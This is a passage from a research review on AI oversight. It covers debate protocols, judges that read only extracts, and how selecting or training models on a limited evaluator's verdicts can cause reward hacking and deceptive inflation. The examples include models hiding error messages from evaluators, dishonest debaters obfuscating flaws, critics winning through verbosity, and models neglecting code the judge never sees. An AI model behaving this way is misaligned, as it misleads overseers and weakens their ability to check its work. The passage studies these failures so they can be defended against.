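For example, an opponent that has read the program with the wrong inequality could propose the list 2, 3 with K = 5. The correct count is one, but the program's sixth line skips the pair. The judge can check that line against those two numbers without searching the program for a bug. If the other side disputes the objection, the debate can continue until the two sides disagree about something the judge can check directly.

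Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize digits from a few random pixels. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge and couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. The table gives the judge's accuracy:

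| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar may change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to an answer first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The second row is the most direct comparison with random pixels, because the judge still had to choose among all ten digits. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 11.5 and 15.0 points, even though the liar chose half the pixels. When the liar had to commit to a digit first, the judge compared only two digits at a time. The honest player had to defeat all nine possible lies, but could reveal different pixels against each one.

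Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't prove that an image wasn't an 8 by showing a gap in the loop.

### How little the judge has to read

In theory, the judge in a debate can read almost nothing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate the minimum number of bits it needs. Their method works like this:

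1. One debater, Alice, does the whole computation and writes down the result of every elementary step.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or gives the number of a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, the result of the step and its two inputs, and checks only that step.

If the computation has m steps, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million steps, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. No method can do much better when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. A judge that reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ places, even if it uses each bit to decide where to look next, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Choosing places at random reduces this minimum by at most three bits.

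This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to carry out or check the solution directly, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments is fixed, however long the argument is.

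In one example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning. It excludes one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent disputes this, human raters consider only that study, and the model wins if about 75% of them agree with the exclusion.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model can write out a complete argument, in steps that people could check if they had enough time.
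- The debaters can predict how people would judge each step.
- If human judgments vary, small changes in them must not add up to a large change in the conclusion. Formally, if the probability of each judgment changes by at most x, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than Kx, for some constant K.

The number of judgments grows with K², and even a fixed number can be large. A few judgments are enough if people always agree, but if they don't, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of a single disputed judgment, even when K = 1. Such proofs seldom use the smallest numbers that would work, but the published protocol is far from practical.

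### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step may be too much work even for a model. A recursive debate avoids this by dividing a claim into smaller claims and examining only the one the opponent disputes. However, a dishonest debater can divide the claim so that nobody can find the false part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a computer can quickly determine that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but no known method can find the factors quickly. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible values of its smaller factor into ten groups, and claim separately for each group that it contains no factor. Both sides know that one of these ten claims is false, but the honest opponent can't tell which one to dispute.

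*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The first debater, the prover, has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the example, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 points off. If the prover divides that claim into ten in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from hiding the flaw. A human judges only the last round, which covers one small piece of the argument.

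They prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. They also prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without using much more computation than the prover. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the original main theorem had an error.

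A conclusion based on a majority of studies is fairly stable. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A program that needs every step to be right is much less stable. Suppose the prover repeatedly divides a 256-step program in half. Both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and it takes eight rounds to reach a single step. If the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/2⁹, or 1/512. Such a small advantage would be hard to detect in training.

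The method rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one when overseeing a powerful model, but not when selecting from a pool with only one correct candidate.

### Quotes and summaries

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of debate with written material. Two models read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge read a debate of up to 900 words but not the story. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that were genuine.

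| What the judge saw | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The arguments seem to have made judging somewhat less accurate. The model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate with both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest side had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotes.

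This is a reason to be cautious about summaries and pseudocode written by a model. They can cover a whole solution in a few lines, but they show the judge the model's claims about the solution rather than parts of the solution itself. For example, plausible pseudocode for the program with the wrong inequality might say that it sorts the list and counts pairs whose sum is at most K, which would hide the bug by describing the correct program.

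A model also has to read each candidate to summarize it. For sixteen candidates of 4,000 tokens, this takes 64,000 tokens, more than the 60,000 that CAPS saves by using extracts. Summaries make more sense when the judge would otherwise read each candidate many times. With 250-token summaries, V1-Infer would need about 112,000 tokens, including the reading needed to write the summaries, instead of 408,000. The model that wrote a candidate could summarize it with less computation while the text is still in its context, but the summary may repeat the model's own misunderstanding.

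### Judges that ask for more

A judge could also start with an extract and request other parts when it is unsure, but this works only if it knows what to ask for. When Khan and colleagues let judges question the debaters, human judges' accuracy didn't change and model judges became slightly less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses the related risk that, when a judge questions only one model, the model's answers can influence which questions the judge asks next.

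Running tests avoids this problem because the evidence doesn't come from another model's account. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ARBITER that sees a whole contest program, runs its own tests, and tries to find an input on which the program fails. On 900 programs, two thirds of them wrong, the underlying model was right about 65% of the time without tools, slightly worse than rejecting every program. Its accuracy was 71.4% with tools and 87.4% after training. Training also raised the share of wrong programs for which it found a failing input from 40.6% to 62.7%, across this set and another containing only faulty programs.

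In a trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge nearly stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy stayed at 56–58%. Deng and colleagues therefore withheld most of the reward for rejecting a program unless the judge found an input that broke it. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove that the program is correct. This kind of judging also produces long responses, with a median of 17,200 tokens in one comparison, about four times the length of an average candidate in the CAPS experiments.

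### When a critic helps

Khan and colleagues' debaters had information that the judge lacked, so their results don't show whether debate helps a judge who can already see the whole answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with contest programs and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions:

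| Task | Writer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and the first result dropped to +7.3 with a simpler prompt. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was only about as good as the judge at this, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had the critic's opinion.

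In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3–10.0 percentage points and they rejected correct ones about as often as before, which is what eliminating candidates requires. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one critique may be enough.

Debate can also mislead a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline could be chance. Using several model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar models, judges in a correct minority gave up their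 answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs.

Critics can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic in training won almost every case by writing at length, until the researchers limited its word count.

### What an opponent can miss

An opponent is useful only if it can find the fault. Two copies of one model may overlook the same bug, and the judge will then see no valid objection. Chen, Kalai and Xi also criticize debate for assuming that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

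The opponent also has to read the whole solution, so debate reduces how much the judge reads but not necessarily the total amount of reading. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the judge is a person or a trusted model that is expensive to run. It is less attractive in a system like CAPS, where the same model would be both opponent and judge.

Some faults have no single location. If a program never handles an empty list, for example, an opponent can't point to a faulty line. The opponent can still help, but only if it identifies the missing case. It can then challenge the other side to show where the program handles that case, which gives the judge one specific thing to check.

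Small errors spread over many steps are even harder to catch. Suppose a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a model gives each a 99.9% chance of success when the true chance is 99%. The model would give the whole plan a 90% chance of success, but the true chance is 37%. Each estimate is off by less than one percentage point, and showing that any one of them is wrong could take hundreds of trials. The assumption about K in doubly-efficient debate excludes cases like this. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but here no single estimate is overconfident enough to attack. A judge would be more likely to notice the problem by looking at how often similar plans had succeeded as a whole.

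## What happens when models are selected or trained by a judge that sees only part

Developers can use a judge's verdict on an extract in three ways. CAPS uses it once, to reject existing candidates. A search over many rounds keeps the candidates the judge prefers, and the model writes new ones based on them. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, so the model learns to write more of what the judge approves. The judge misses flaws outside the extract in all three cases, but only repeated selection and training can make such flaws more common in the model's later outputs.

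### Rejecting once from a fixed pool

Using extracts only to reject candidates is fairly safe in principle, because a bad candidate with a good opening only advances to the next round, where the judge reads it in full. The model also wrote every candidate before the judge saw any, so it couldn't tailor them to the judge's verdicts.

Elimination can even reduce the risk of submitting a wrong solution if the judge can reject every candidate. Suppose one of sixteen candidates is correct. A judge that reads candidates in full passes 90% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones, and the developer submits a random candidate from those that pass. An earlier round in which the judge reads only extracts would remove half the pool and keep the correct candidate 70% of the time.

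| | Submits a correct solution | Submits a wrong one | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading of all sixteen | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Extracts first, then full reading | 45% | 39% | 16% |

With extracts first, fewer wrong candidates get a chance to slip through the full reading.

One objection is that the first round may already have removed the good candidates. In this example, all eight remaining candidates are wrong 30% of the time, and in 57% of those cases at least one passes the full reading. CAPS does worse because its final always produces a winner, so in these cases it always picks a wrong candidate.

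The judge may also make mistakes when it reads a candidate in full, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that these mistakes are unrelated to those it makes on extracts. If the judge misunderstands the problem, it may accept the same wrong candidates both times. In the extreme case, every wrong candidate that would pass the full reading also survives the first round, on extracts. The wrong candidates that survive then pass the full reading 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the developer submits a wrong solution 61% of the time, more often than without the extracts.

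A judge can fail badly even when it reads the whole answer. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge answers to 421 coding problems. The answers came from a smaller Qwen model and two versions of it with extra training, one rewarded by test results and the other by a judge's verdicts. The table shows how many answers were valid Python, and how often at least one of 128 answers to a problem passed each check.

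| | Valid Python | Judge approves | Judge approves and code is valid | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on test results | 37.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

Most of the invalid programs had a mismatched closing bracket. The judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer, yet approved 60.6% of the invalid answers from the model trained on a judge's verdicts. The test results are less informative because many problems didn't give the function name the tests expected.

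The judge was weak but saw whole answers, so the result isn't evidence about judging from extracts. It also isn't evidence that the model learned to fool its judge. In an earlier run on these problems, only 0.42% of the answers from the same two trained versions were invalid, and the version trained on test results later failed just as badly. Fetanat couldn't identify the cause, which may have been a fault in the released files or in how the software loaded them.

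### Selecting over many rounds

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested what happens when a judge's scores help decide which programs a model builds on. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two with the highest scores were the starting point for the next eight. Half of each score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which read the whole program. A separate set of hidden tests measured correctness but did not affect which programs were selected.

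One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) should become (1, 3), but (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate. By the last round of the first run, the combined score averaged 0.97 out of 1, but the average share of hidden checks passed had fallen to 0.667. Every program passed the visible tests, so the judge's scores must have averaged about 0.94. In the first run, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 while failing a hidden check, and in the second run, 93 of 96 did.

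The winning program contained this condition:

```
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

The `+ 1` wrongly joins (1, 2) and (3, 4). The judge found the line and described its effect but still gave the program full marks for handling touching intervals correctly, so showing the judge more text could not have helped.

The correctness figure of 0.667 is also too high, because one of the three hidden checks tested something the task never asked for. Without that check, the figure is 0.5.

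The mistake was there from the beginning, although Gozel describes the result as the search gaming the judge. All but three programs in the second run combined a high score with a failed hidden check, so at least five of the first eight must have done so. The search seems to have preserved a common mistake that the judge also made. If a judge sees only part of the output, repeated selection could also preserve faults that the judge would recognize if it saw them.

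Gozel also tested a defense called commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before seeing any candidate and accepts only candidates that match its solution. On the interval task, this eliminated the high-scoring wrong programs in both runs. On a duration-parsing task, it increased them from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's solution accepted malformed input.

A developer can check for this risk by having the judge attempt the task a few times. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and as a judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. Commit-first judging with Opus may have succeeded partly by luck. If Opus solves the interval task one time in three, its solutions would be correct in both runs only 11% of the time.

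### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare pairs of a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then favors outputs with high predicted rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

Let G be the true value of everything the model did. The evaluator sees part of it, considers what the rest might have been, and arrives at an estimate, G_obs. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF maximizes the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

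E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) is the overestimate

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs) is the underestimate

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a model that is truly optimal:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained model looks better to the evaluator, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the trained model by less on average, but its true performance is worse, because it gave up something valuable to make a good impression.

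The first definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Suppose training produces a model that looks better than the optimal one but is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must then occur, provided the same behavior always looks the same to the evaluator. Showing the evaluator a fixed extract meets this condition. The proof uses the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. If a model looks better and is worse, the average of this difference must have grown, so the overestimates rose or the underestimates fell.

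In one example, a model installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The model can hide error messages, and if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, training favors hiding them. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator suspects that a missing message means the model skipped the installation, training favors writing long logs, even though the evaluator would rather not read them.

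The same thing could happen with code. Suppose a model has ten units of effort to divide between the first 20 lines of a program and the rest. Each part has a 20% chance of being sound with no effort, and each unit spent on a part raises its chance by 8 percentage points. The program works only if both parts are sound, but the judge sees only the first 20 lines and rewards the model when they are sound.

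| Effort on opening and rest | Sound opening (the reward) | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 60% | 36% |
| 8 and 2 | 84% | 30% |
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 20% |

The model gets no reward for effort on the unseen part, so training pushes it toward the bottom row. The reward rises from 60% to 100%, while correctness falls from 36% to 20%. A judge that still uses a figure of 60% for the share of hidden parts that are sound will overestimate the share of correct programs by a factor of three.

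The same judge would still be useful for selecting once from a fixed pool. If the model divides its effort evenly, rejecting every program with an unsound opening raises the share of correct ones from 36% to 60%. The opening is informative as long as the model isn't rewarded for putting extra effort into it.

### Evidence from training

The best-known experiment on training with limited evaluators is now two years old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose:

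| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming experiment, the reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

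The evidence from the story experiments is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. Training also cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. In their full post on ICLR Blogposts, they reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the complete story to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

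The cut stories were only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where training had also cut off about a third of the problem statements.

The reward models in the story experiments were given the whole answer but not the source, like the uninformed judges that Kumar and colleagues tested. The programming reward is closer to judging from a partial view, because its two simple tests show how a program behaves on only two inputs.

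In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, whatever the reasoning. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, according to a larger model that checked the steps. When they reduced the reward for a correct answer with flawed reasoning from 1 to 0, flawed reasoning became less common and final answers became more accurate.

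The unrewarded part did get worse in another experiment. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also rewarded only correct final answers, on grade-school mathematics. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each one were slower and less accurate than with solutions from before this training.

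In both experiments, the reward came from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. A judge that sees only an extract usually has no correct answer to compare against, so a model could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes about the visible part.

One result seems to suggest that openings are enough for training. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on pairs of chat responses, keeping only the beginning of each. On a standard test, the reward models reached the following accuracy:

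| Share of each response kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% |
| 40% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% |

However, the people or models that labeled the better response in each pair had judged the full responses. Qi and colleagues also trained chat models directly on the shortened pairs, with similar results. But those pairs were fixed in advance, so a model couldn't gain by moving its faults into the missing half. Qi and colleagues warn that such training may improve test scores while aligning only the openings of responses.

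A direct test would be to train one model on verdicts about extracts and another on verdicts about whole solutions, then compare the parts of their solutions that the judge of extracts never saw. None of these studies did that, and neither did Lin and colleagues, who used CAPS only to choose among finished candidates.

Measuring the judge's accuracy on existing outputs can't replace such a test. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge full responses to open-ended questions, either with true-or-false verdicts or with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet training on them produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings had fewer ties, so the models had more differences to learn from. Similarly, a judge that sees only an extract could be almost as accurate on existing outputs as one that sees everything, and still provide a poor reward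 if the model learns to exploit what the judge can't see.

### Making the unseen part count

If the model can't predict which part the judge will see, it has no incentive to neglect a particular part. In the example with ten units of effort, suppose the judge is equally likely to see the opening or the rest. The judge then approves 60% of programs however the model divides its effort. But the model also has no incentive to choose the even split, which makes the most programs correct, because each verdict covers only one part and a correct program needs both.

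Lang and colleagues suggest mixing partial evaluations with full ones, which take more effort. Suppose the judge rewards the programs it reads in full only if they are correct, and rewards the others for a sound opening. In this example, the model will put all its effort into the opening unless the judge reads more than 56% of the programs in full. The developer can use fewer full readings by giving them more weight. If the judge reads only 10% in full, each full verdict must count more than 11 times as much as a partial one.

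Another approach is to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software-installation examples. They used a simulated evaluator and knew its beliefs exactly, whereas nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs that precisely. Training found the best behavior in all but one version, where the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify it.

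Running the code can also help, but the choice of tests matters. In Gozel's interval task, the visible tests contained no input on which the correct and faulty programs behaved differently, but a hidden test with random inputs caught the fault on its first case. A model trained repeatedly on the same few tests, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Even a syntax check would have exposed the damage in Fetanat's experiment, though many programs with valid syntax still failed the tests.

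### Training models to write solutions that are easier to check

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a large model and a much smaller one, called the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model practices two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.
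3. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions added, and the process repeats.

Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. Training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of that size. When the verifier was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard to check.

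Training a model to write checkable solutions lowered its accuracy, an effect researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the answer right.

Kim and Lee try to avoid this drawback by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check. On grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' reached 22.3%, but Kim and Lee suggest that it may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the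 translations easier to check.

The translator is meant to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. The verifier therefore has to catch the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, so the method could also reduce how much a judge has to read. In mathematics, the judge can check the translated solution on its own. With code, checking the translation is useful only if it is the program the developer will run.
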